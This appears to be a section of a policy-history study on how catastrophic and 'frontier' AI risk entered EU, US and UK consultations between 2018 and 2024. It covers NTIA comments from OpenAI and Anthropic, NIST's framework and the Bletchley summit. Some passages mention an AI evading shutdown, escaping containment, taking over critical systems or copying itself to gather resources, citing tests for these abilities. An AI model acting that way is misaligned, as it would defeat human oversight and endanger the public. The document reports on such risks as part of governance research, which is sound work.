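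Human oversight mostly came to mean that a person could check or overrule a particular decision, though it might also have covered the fear of losing control. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wanted the people overseeing a high-risk system to have something like a "stop" button. This rule is based on the assumption that the button will work, which researchers who worry about loss of control doubt for much more capable systems.

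### A "highly controversial" passage

The draft ended its ethics chapter with a list of critical concerns: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, scoring citizens, autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". The experts said the last of these had been "highly controversial" among them and asked respondents for their views.

They gave three examples of a longer-term concern: AI with subjective experience, which might suffer; AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements; and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. According to a footnote, each generation of a self-improving system would design the next, with no guarantee that the original goals would survive. The system could therefore lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

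The experts conceded that the probability might be very low, but argued that the harm could be very high, so it was sensible to keep assessing these risks and to fund research to reduce the uncertainty. The White House had taken a similar position in 2016.

The consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew 506 contributions, according to Rugani's *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (2023). Respondents included the telecoms association ETNO, the European Humanist Federation (a civil society body) and the research network CLAIRE, which had nine specialists in ethics, law and society analyse the draft. Smuha reports that the comments conflicted on several topics, most sharply over artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, but does not say how many respondents took each side.

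The experts were just as divided, and they argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks in general deserved assessment, but they could not agree whether these examples were real risks. The split often cut across the groups that members represented, such as companies and campaigners.

The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept a short passage on longer-term concerns and called for regular assessment of them. They moved the examples to a footnote, added there that many people thought the examples unrealistic, and dropped the explanation of how a self-improving system might drift away from human values.

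The group's procedure probably contributed to this. Members adopted the document by consensus, and anyone could refuse to sign and write a dissent instead, but nobody did. Under the consensus rule, a claim that some members found fanciful could stay in the document only if it was worded in a way they were willing to sign.

Respondents had more influence where they agreed with one another. The experts added a section on conflicts between principles and a requirement on social and environmental wellbeing. They also dropped "do good" as a principle, because doing good did not seem to be a moral duty in every case, for example in basic research.

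### From voluntary principles to law

Some critics accused the group of "ethics-washing", or offering voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. Smuha rejects the charge and points out that the same experts recommended in June 2019 that the EU explore binding rules for the critical concerns. They also wanted officials to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

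The Commission published its white paper on 19 February 2020 and took comments until 14 June. The European Commission asked about three topics: how to support the use of AI, what a future regulatory framework should contain, and how rules on safety and liability should change. Rugani gives the official breakdown of the 1,215 contributions:

| Type of respondent | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 |
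| Companies and business associations | 352 |
| Civil society, including trade unions | 160 |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 |
| Public authorities | 73 |
| Others | 72 |

Of those who responded, 42% wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought existing law might need changes to close gaps, and 3% thought current law was fully sufficient. On scope, 43% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk uses, while 31% had doubts about that limit.

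The questionnaire listed six concerns for respondents to rate: that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to get, or be inaccurate. A person who feared losing control of advanced AI could rate safety as very important and explain why in a text box, but the rating would look the same as one from a person worried about a driverless car's brakes. The official percentages therefore cannot show how many respondents were concerned about catastrophic risk.

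### What organisations wanted

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses the ratings given by 505 organisations. It excludes 711 of the 1,216 responses: 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Of the 505 organisations, 201 were businesses or business associations, 109 were NGOs or consumer groups, 85 were academic and 110 were others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

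The study averaged each organisation's six concern ratings into one score from 1 to 5. It did the same for six questions about mandatory requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and the quality of training data. It then used regression to estimate the average score for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
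| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted lighter rules, but on average they still rated the mandatory requirements as important. Technology firms scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, an only marginally significant difference, and wanted about the same level of regulation. The gap between businesses and others was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

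These scores have limits. Most answers are near the top of the scale, so the scores cannot show who supported regulation most strongly. Averaging the ratings also hides what respondents had in mind, although Tallberg and colleagues found similar patterns when they analysed each question separately. The 119 responses from outside the EU probably included some of the American and British institutes that worked on catastrophic risk. Adding these responses back did not change the main results, but the ratings could not have revealed a specific concern with catastrophic risk. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also found that ratings for safety barely correlated with what respondents wrote.

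### How companies argued about innovation

Companies mostly argued that particular rules would cost too much, and few opposed regulation outright. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, told the Commission that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". DigitalEurope, which represents the digital industry, asked the Commission to avoid "burdensome requirements" for firms that sell worldwide. The aerospace company Thales objected that the consultation itself dwelt on concerns at the expense of opportunities.

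ETNO responded more favorably to the draft guidelines and suggested that an ethical approach could give European products a competitive advantage. The experts had similarly written that trust would encourage people to use AI and that they did not mean to stifle innovation. Part of the innovation framing was therefore official policy before the companies replied, so they were left to argue about how much regulation would build trust and how much would drive business away.

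The disputes of 2020 were about liability, paperwork and the definition of high risk. None of the company comments that Tallberg and colleagues quote deals with catastrophic risk, although the Center for Data Innovation had directly attacked fears of extinction in 2017.

### The Lords ask about risk planning

In Britain, the House of Lords had appointed a Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to examine how government prepares for extreme risks of all kinds. Its members included Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI committee, and Lord Rees. Lord Browne of Ladyton declared that he was a visiting researcher at CSER. Parliament numbered CSER's written submission 63, so the committee had probably received several dozen. Witnesses came from universities, research institutes, industry and the media.

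On 13 January 2021, Simon Beard of CSER was one of four witnesses at a House of Lords session on technology (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). He criticised the national security risk assessment, the classified document on which British planning relied. He said it covered only the immediate future, treated risks as separate outside events, and paid most attention to attacks and very little to failures that spread through whole systems. He also said outsiders could not review it properly because it was secret.

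Beard also said CSER had found that the Ministry of Defence, when buying new technologies, assessed their risks only under current conditions and did not consider how they would interact with the technology that existed 10, 20 or 30 years later.

Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence asked the peers to imagine a committee considering the steam engine 200 years earlier. Its members might have worried about exploding boilers and crushed hands, but missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of cities. He recommended that government start from outcomes it wanted to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI might make each one more likely.

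Existential risk from AI was mentioned by name only once, when John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* used it to show how widely experts disagreed. He put the computer scientist Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. Beard, who joked about sounding like a doom-monger, spoke mostly about food supply, climate change, biosecurity and planning methods.

Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce told the peers that people discussing AI ethics talked "an awful lot about fairness" and too little about trustworthiness and safety. She said a system could be reliably harmful if it did appalling things exactly as its programmers intended. Her idea of safety covered physical, psychological, economic and democratic harm, so her complaint was broader than a warning about advanced AI. It is still good evidence that someone outside the research institutes saw the imbalance.

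The committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021 and recommended a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. CSER's case for better foresight suited this inquiry much better than its warnings had suited the AI committee, because peers reforming the whole system of risk planning did not have to decide whether superintelligence was realistic.

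### Systems without an intended purpose

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allow high-risk systems only if they met certain requirements. Most other systems would face light duties or none. Those requirements for high-risk systems came partly from the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, which more than 350 organisations had helped to test.

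Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider described in instructions and marketing. The listed areas included recruitment, education, credit and policing. The Commission took public feedback on the proposal until August 2021, and companies and business associations were the largest group of respondents.

The Future of Life Institute argued in its response that this approach would miss general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could summarise documents, write advertisements and draft code, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks.

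Suppose a developer sells access to such a model for "text generation", and a recruitment firm then uses it to rank job applicants. Only the second use is a high-risk purpose, and the developer never stated it, so the developer has no duties under the proposal. The recruitment firm has to show that the system meets the requirements, including those on training data, even though it did not choose the data and probably cannot inspect it. If the model has a flaw, hundreds of other firms' products may have the same flaw.

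Groups worried about catastrophic risk could now argue that a developer might have duties before anyone had chosen a use for its model. Legislators could accept this argument without believing in superintelligence, even if they cared only about biased recruitment. Once they accepted it, they could also consider requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, whose work centres on fairness and corporate power, joined other critics in urging the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI.

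Companies reasonably replied that many of the Act's requirements make sense only for a known task. A developer can measure how accurately a system reads X-rays, for instance, but there is no single accuracy score for a model that can do almost anything. Developers also said they could not foresee every use. In 2022, according to *Time* magazine, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. This reply is a persuasive argument against applying the same checklist to every model, but it does not justify freeing developers from all duties, since they alone can examine the training process.

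EU governments changed their position on general-purpose AI systems between 2021 and 2022. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing negotiations between member states, proposed that these systems should not fall under the high-risk rules merely because they were general. France took the chair in 2022 and proposed duties for them. On 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes, and left the details for later.

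The Future of Life Institute's contribution is hard to judge, because national officials could also see for themselves what GPT-3 could do. The final 2024 Act went further than the 2022 agreement and created separate duties for general-purpose models, which a code of practice later spelled out.

### The American standards agency

The US Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In a July 2021 request for information, NIST asked how organisations managed these risks and which characteristics made a system trustworthy. It suggested accuracy, explainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security and the reduction of harmful bias, which were almost the same terms as the European ones.

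NIST published two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2022 and reported receiving about 400 sets of formal comments on them from more than 240 organisations. Companies, trade associations, universities and civil society groups took part. Because the framework would be voluntary, companies had less reason to oppose it than to oppose the EU's proposed AI Act.

Some researchers used the process to ask for explicit attention to catastrophic risk. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and colleagues, 2022) recommended that developers look for unintended uses and misuse and include the potential for catastrophe in their risk assessments. It also made proposals on human rights, and presented its recommendations as practical steps that could fit into a standard.

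NIST released the first full version of the framework in January 2023. Most of it concerns familiar qualities such as reliability, transparency and fairness. In a passage on setting priorities, however, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. This is stronger than the EU guidelines, in which the experts had asked only for regular assessment of longer-term concerns. But NIST did not set a threshold for catastrophic risk or say who should decide when a system had reached it, and companies had no legal duty to follow the advice.

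## 2023 in the United States: AI companies ask for rules on the most capable models

Before 2023, most of what governments heard about catastrophic AI risk came from research institutes. In June 2023 OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier, told the US government that future models might threaten public safety. It supported licensing the companies that would build them. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, wanted developers to register very large training runs with their government before starting them.

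Both companies were answering NTIA, the agency that later consulted on open-weight models. NTIA had not asked about catastrophe.

### How "frontier" became a policy word

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, so the models that qualify change every few months. The older term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers coined in 2021, refers to a model that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a foundation model, but by 2023 it was far behind the frontier. Stanford HAI (2023) and Princeton researchers still focused their comment to NTIA on foundation models.

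Policy papers made danger part of the meaning of "frontier" AI. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several institutes published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, on testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It was probably not the first policy paper to use the word, but its definition became a standard one. Under that definition, even the best model in the world would not count as frontier AI if it could not plausibly do serious harm.

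Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Centre for the Governance of AI started inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which wrote to MPs in 2016. The claim therefore reached companies partly through people who moved between research institutes and companies or wrote papers together.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (June 2023) is among the first company submissions to use "frontier" for a class of systems that government should treat separately. It puts the word in quotation marks only once, when describing Anthropic's own work, and elsewhere refers to frontier labs, frontier models and frontier AI systems without them. An earlier example may exist, since Anthropic had also answered a federal request about research strategy in 2022. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) uses the phrase "frontier AI development" once, but its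 usual term is "highly capable foundation models".

Microsoft's wording changed during 2023. In July, Microsoft (2023) pledged to support licensing for "highly capable models". By October, the company was backing a global licensing regime for frontier models in its response to the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

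The White House also used the word "frontier", in its plain sense. In July seven companies made voluntary commitments about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Eight more companies joined in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that the White House then changed the wording so that each company's commitments covered models more powerful than its own best one. It probably did so because few of the new companies were about to overtake GPT-4, so the July wording would have committed them to very little.

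The companies' leaders used stronger words outside the consultation. On 30 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two weeks later OpenAI sent NTIA a comment that did not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic", so a search of the 2023 comments for the vocabulary of 2017 would miss it. Anthropic's comment used "existential" once, to describe another organisation's work.

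A search for "frontier" would not work much better. It would find a footnote in NTIA's notice that cites a hearing on hiring discrimination called "A New Civil Rights Frontier". It would also find *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, in which Hammond (2023) wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that "frontier LLMs" had so far posed "demonstrably limited risk".

### What NTIA asked

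NTIA published its notice on 13 April 2023 and took comments until 12 June. Its 34 questions on accountability dealt mainly with audits, assessments and certifications that could show whether an AI system deserved trust. One question listed eight goals for such checks, including avoiding discrimination, limiting misinformation, protecting privacy and giving people a way to contest decisions. Another was about the possible effect on innovation and American competitiveness.

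None of the questions contained "frontier", "catastrophic" or "existential". The closest was a question about whether accountability could deal with collective harms, and its list of examples ended with "emergent risks". The notice did invite comments on relevant matters that the questions didn't cover.

Anthropic raised its concerns in its answers to NTIA's technical questions. NTIA asked how often audits should happen, and Anthropic proposed one for any training run above a certain size. Asked about record-keeping, it proposed that developers register such runs in advance. When NTIA asked how to scale rules to risk, Anthropic suggested testing whether a model could copy itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons or launch cyberattacks. Beard had raised his concerns in much the same way in his 2017 submission to the Lords.

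The White House held a separate consultation on national AI priorities that summer, and its request for information was much closer to the companies' concerns. Officials asked directly about national security risks and whether registration or licensing in other industries could serve as a model. A week before the request came out, Altman had suggested "licensing or registration requirements" in written testimony to the Senate, which *AI labs' statements on governance* reproduces. Officials may have had the idea already, but anyone who discussed licences in a submission was now answering an official question.

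### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Both companies wanted special rules for the most capable models, but their proposals differed. Anthropic's relied heavily on external red teaming, in which outside testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Supports them for future generations of the most capable models | Does not ask for them, but wants compulsory external red teaming before release |
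| Registration | Suggests it for training runs likely to produce highly capable models | Wants compulsory, confidential registration before large runs begin |
| Threshold | Capability beyond that of models "previously shown to be safe" | A risk threshold from capability tests, with training compute as a stopgap |
| Evaluations | Is developing tests for dangerous capabilities; sees open questions about outside assessors | Wants public funding for tests and compulsory disclosure of methods and results |
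| Existing law | Many laws already apply, and sector rules are a critical part of accountability | Copyright and privacy law have fallen behind; developers should not carry all liability |

OpenAI compared the licences it proposed to those in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. A developer would need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. OpenAI added that government could license suppliers of computing power, which would help with enforcement.

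The tests such a system would depend on barely existed. OpenAI's automated evaluations measured things like erotic, hateful and self-harm content. The company was still "exploring and building" tests for dangerous capabilities, and experts would have to run some of them by hand.

Anthropic warned that many people outside AI labs thought evaluation was more mature than it was. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether Anthropic's model could "survive and spread" by copying itself and acquiring resources. The work was difficult and took a good deal of Anthropic's staff time.

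In its answers, Anthropic proposed registration for training runs of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. It also wrote that rules based mainly on compute would cover too many models or too few, because a model's danger depends on its capabilities. It therefore treated compute as a rough proxy until better tests were available. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the proposed threshold, so the rule would probably not have applied to any model then on sale.

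Some of Anthropic's proposals would have had an effect similar to licensing, though it did not ask for licences. If a model exceeded the risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to stop deployment and tell regulators, who could review the model before its release. The licence OpenAI proposed would apply earlier, before the developer created the model.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Anthropic's comment. Officials may not have taken the number from the comment, since the companies and the White House had been talking all summer.

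### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) quotes Google's filing, which supported a "hub-and-spoke approach" instead of a new "Department of AI". NIST, the standards agency, would be the hub and would advise the regulators who already oversaw banks, hospitals and other industries. This approach treats AI risk as depending mainly on where people use the technology. It is weaker on dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use, because no sector regulator is responsible for a model still in training.

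Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, agreed with Altman. MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI* reports that the company endorsed a new agency in its May policy paper, *Governing AI*, and warned that some users of highly capable models would not be well-intentioned. Microsoft's July pledge added a wider "know-your-customer" system, a type of identity check used in banking.

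Meta's commercial position was different again because it published its models. A licence that depends on controlling who can use a model is awkward for such a company, which cannot recall downloaded copies. Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024) observed that Microsoft and OpenAI, which largely kept their systems closed, had driven much of Washington's conversation, while Meta and Google had promoted more open systems. Meta did sign the July commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI.

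### Who else replied

NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. The most useful outside analysis is *Where are the good policy ideas?* by Imbue, an AI company that had submitted a comment. Imbue downloaded the comments, removed duplicates and throwaway entries, sorted the commenters by type, counted some phrases and looked for themes. It also published its dataset.

| Type of commenter | Comments, by Imbue's count |
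|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,262 |
| Non-profits | 76 |
| Corporations | 52 |
| Industry groups | 31 |
| Academic groups | 27 |
| Congress | 2 |

Individuals wrote 87% of the comments. Imbue found that most of them touched on at least one of six themes: economic disruption, bias, safety and human values, malicious or misleading uses, privacy, and bad regulation. The safety theme, which included fears that AI would harm or manipulate people or lack human values, partly overlaps with frontier-risk language. Imbue gave a few example comments for each theme but no totals, so its analysis does not show how many individuals feared a catastrophe.

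Imbue described "risk-based" regulation as a near consensus among corporations. Twenty of the 52 corporations (38%) used that exact phrase, and others, including Microsoft, used similar wording such as "risk management". Imbue was the only one of the twenty to oppose risk-based regulation. It thought that making companies legally liable for the harm they cause would restrain them more than audits would. This preference affects its criticism of other companies, but anyone can check its counts. Imbue also found that 27 corporations mentioned NIST, and that every mention of the agency's risk framework, or of a similar standard, was favourable.

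OpenAI and Anthropic were not typical of corporate commenters, most of whom used the innovation framing. Few companies wanted the government to control who could build their main product. ADP, the payroll company, favoured self-regulation or "soft law" for the near term and warned that prescriptive rules might slow innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wanted risk-based rules that filled gaps in existing law.

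Rights and consumer groups doubted that audits would achieve much without laws behind them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), in *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), insisted on mandatory impact assessments and enforceable remedies. Garcia (2023), in the consumer group's *Comments of Public Knowledge*, wanted accountability measures under democratic control. The Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank, told NTIA that audits alone would be insufficient, citing a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) described the time as "a critical moment" for the federal government.

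These groups and Anthropic both wanted compulsory checks but disagreed about what to check. The rights groups were mostly concerned with systems already making decisions about people, such as hiring software, while Anthropic concentrated on what future models might be able to do. Anthropic also addressed fairness. It described a test for social bias that took eight researchers six months to build, and noted that AI could be unfair in ways that ordinary software could not.

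They disagreed more sharply about liability. Anthropic argued that developers could not foresee every use of a general-purpose model and that customers who built products on it should share responsibility. Senator Richard Durbin, writing for the Senate Judiciary Committee, told NTIA that accountability must include possible civil liability, and he wanted Congress to look for gaps where strict liability might be appropriate.

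Safety non-profits are harder to pick out in the figures because Imbue put all 76 non-profits in one group. On the day of NTIA's notice, a LessWrong forum post, *[Link/crosspost] [US] NTIA* (2023), encouraged people with knowledge of AI safety to comment. ARC also had influence because Anthropic offered ARC's work as a model for the outside audits that government might one day require.

### What NTIA kept

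An NTIA employee read every comment, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (NTIA, 2024), the introduction to the agency's final report of March 2024. The report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman and NTIA staff, 2024), contains eight recommendations. The most demanding is that federal agencies should require independent evaluation or certification of some high-risk systems, in certain cases before release.

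NTIA agreed with both Anthropic and the rights groups on this point. But it defined high risk as the rights groups did, as a risk to rights or safety that depends on how and where people use a system. Anthropic had asked for a confidential register of training runs, while NTIA recommended registers of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits, which would record what happened after a model's release. NTIA mentioned licensing only as an alternative to pre-release certification in some cases.

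The summary lists the risks of AI as false outputs, unlawful discrimination, lost jobs and damage to privacy, safety and security, but does not name catastrophe or loss of control. NTIA still put "frontier" in quotation marks when it described the companies that had made the White House commitments. However, NTIA concluded in *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) that obligations should be proportionate to a system's "risks and capabilities", which left room for the companies' argument for rules on the most capable models.

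NTIA may have had less reason to deal with frontier models because the executive order had already done so by setting up the reporting rule. In February 2024 the government also established an AI Safety Institute at NIST, which NTIA called an important step. The thin coverage of catastrophic risk in NTIA's report therefore does not show that the whole government rejected the concern.

Supporters of lighter regulation objected to the result. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that the proposals would push businesses to hire auditors and lawyers when they needed engineers.

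### Why the companies asked for rules

The companies may have used this language because they believed it, because they expected regulation anyway and wanted to shape it early, or because they wanted rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves, a form of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

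When compliance has a large fixed cost, it takes a bigger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests, paperwork and security for a licence cost $10 million a year. That is 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion, and half the budget of one that spends $20 million. The larger company might gain from the rule even though both pay the same amount. But the effect depends heavily on the threshold. If the rule applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the small developer pays nothing until it tries to train a model of that size. The rule then costs the leading developers money immediately and makes it more expensive for others to catch up later.

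OpenAI suggested licences for models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". On a natural reading, once the leading developer's model had passed its safety tests, a rival could build an equally capable one without a licence. The leader would need a new licence for each advance, so the rule would burden it more than its rivals. That would change if regulators required each developer to prove safety separately, or if licences for computing providers made it harder for small firms to buy computing power.

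There are other reasons to doubt a simple story of regulatory capture. Google opposed a new agency, though it could have afforded a licence as easily as anyone. Anthropic asked for public computing resources for universities and warned that a handful of private companies would otherwise control AI development. However, Anthropic also reported that skilled red teamers worked almost exclusively in private labs and that auditors still relied heavily on lab staff, so compulsory outside testing might have depended on people whom the leading companies had trained. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest and proposed staff exchanges, which might spread the expertise but could also bring auditors closer to the companies.

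The companies did not invent their concern for the consultation, and there is good evidence that it was sincere. OpenAI staff had contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, when nobody was close to licensing AI models, and Anthropic's tests with ARC began five months before NTIA's notice. But people who sincerely believe in a danger can still prefer the remedy that suits their employer.

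The companies' wish to shape rules early explains what they left out of their proposals. In 2022 OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In 2023 it supported licences for "future generations" of models, while telling NTIA that existing laws already covered its current products. Anthropic wanted government to require external red teaming and outside evaluation, which it was already doing. A company that expects regulation has a reason to offer its own practices as the standard, whether or not it also worries about the risks.

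A company can have all three motives at once, and its submissions alone are not enough to tell them apart. Records of internal discussions would be the best evidence, especially on whether staff talked about competitors when they chose a threshold. The next best is how a company responds to a bill with real penalties. A company that mainly fears catastrophe should accept a strict rule that applies only to the leading developers. One that mainly wants to shape the rules would support the bill in principle and try to weaken its enforcement. One that seeks protection from rivals would oppose exemptions for small developers and open models.

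Burdensome steps that companies took without a legal duty are a third kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues measured such steps by turning the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scoring 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple, which joined the commitments in 2024, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, took the top six places.

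The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. Anthropic had told NTIA in 2023 that no single employee should be able to access or change the weights alone. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. The average of 17% across all 16 companies on three indicators implies that the other five, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, together met 8 of a possible 15.

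This is modest evidence that the concern was sincere rather than empty talk, at least among the companies that had asked for rules. The scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. It is also impossible to tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the commitments. The companies' 2025 submissions are a further test because they went to an administration more interested in competition with China, and sincere concern should have persisted despite the change of audience.

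## 2023 and early 2024 in Britain and Australia: governments adopt the word "frontier"

While officials at the US NTIA were still putting "frontier" in quotation marks, the British government used the word in the name of a taskforce and published its own definition of frontier AI. Australian officials began using the word within months. In the first half of 2023, both governments opened consultations that were mostly about how to regulate particular uses of AI. By February 2024, both were treating the most capable models as a separate problem.

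### A British taskforce changes its name

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper on its "pro-innovation approach" to AI. The paper listed five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors without a new law. The government received 409 responses. According to *New AI rules on the horizon for GenAI*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the AI and technology industry sent the most, followed by the arts.

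Official language changed while officials were still considering those responses. This chronology comes from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

| 2023 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Announced a taskforce on "foundation models" |
| 24 April | Gave it £100 million to build national capability and encourage the use of safe models |
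| 7 June | Announced a global summit on AI safety |
| 7 July | Disbanded the AI Council, which had promoted AI in business and society |
| 7 September | Renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 9 September | Disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| 1–2 November | Held the summit and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute |

The white paper consultation, which received 409 written responses, is unlikely to have caused this change, because it closed on 21 June, two weeks after the announcement of the summit. On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". The government had already written in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. Ministers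 gave this concern much more prominence in 2023, and the companies' access to the Prime Minister is a likelier reason for that than the consultation.

The older priorities became less prominent. The two bodies that ministers disbanded had worked on adoption and data ethics. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the Lords committee that the reason was agility, not a loss of interest in responsible innovation. Work on fairness continued, for example through a £400,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge, but the AI Safety Institute had £100 million for its first two financial years.

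### MPs list an "existential challenge"

In October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI. The same committee, under an earlier name, had heard the "Terminator" question in 2016. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told the MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

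The MPs' interim report of August 2023 lists twelve challenges for AI governance, beginning with bias and ending with the "existential challenge". Their predecessors had put research on loss of control in a passage about software verification, so giving the subject its own heading was a real change. But the MPs presented the idea that AI is a major threat to human life as a view that some people held, and they framed the response in terms of security, writing that if such a threat was possible, governance would have to protect the nation from it.

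### What officials wrote for Bletchley

A week before the summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with two annexes. The Government Office for Science wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* and labelled it as not a statement of policy. Its officials did desk research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, so their evidence was separate from the white paper consultation.

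The officials used "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. Unlike the definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 policy paper, it does not require a model to be dangerous. A government could therefore discuss frontier AI without conceding that any model was dangerous, which probably helped the word to spread. The officials applied the definition inconsistently. They counted the large models of October 2023 as frontier AI, but also wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition".

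The officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if people misused it or failed to align or control it. They added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. These three conditions are not independent, however. A system capable of taking over critical systems would probably also be good at avoiding shutdown, so multiplying the separate probabilities of the three conditions would understate the risk.

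The experts also disagreed about when artificial general intelligence might arrive, with estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years. The officials cautioned that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally could not examine the models. The officials set the concept aside because a model could be dangerous in some respects without matching people at everything. Like the White House in 2016, they thought that work on present risks would help prepare for some future ones.

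At the summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Australia, adopted frontier-risk language by signing the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, and named problems of control among the causes.

### What the Lords heard

The Lords committee that compiled the chronology had opened its own inquiry into large language models in 2023, chaired by Baroness Stowell. The committee looked three years ahead, heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, who had appeared with Nick Bostrom before the earlier Lords AI committee in 2017.

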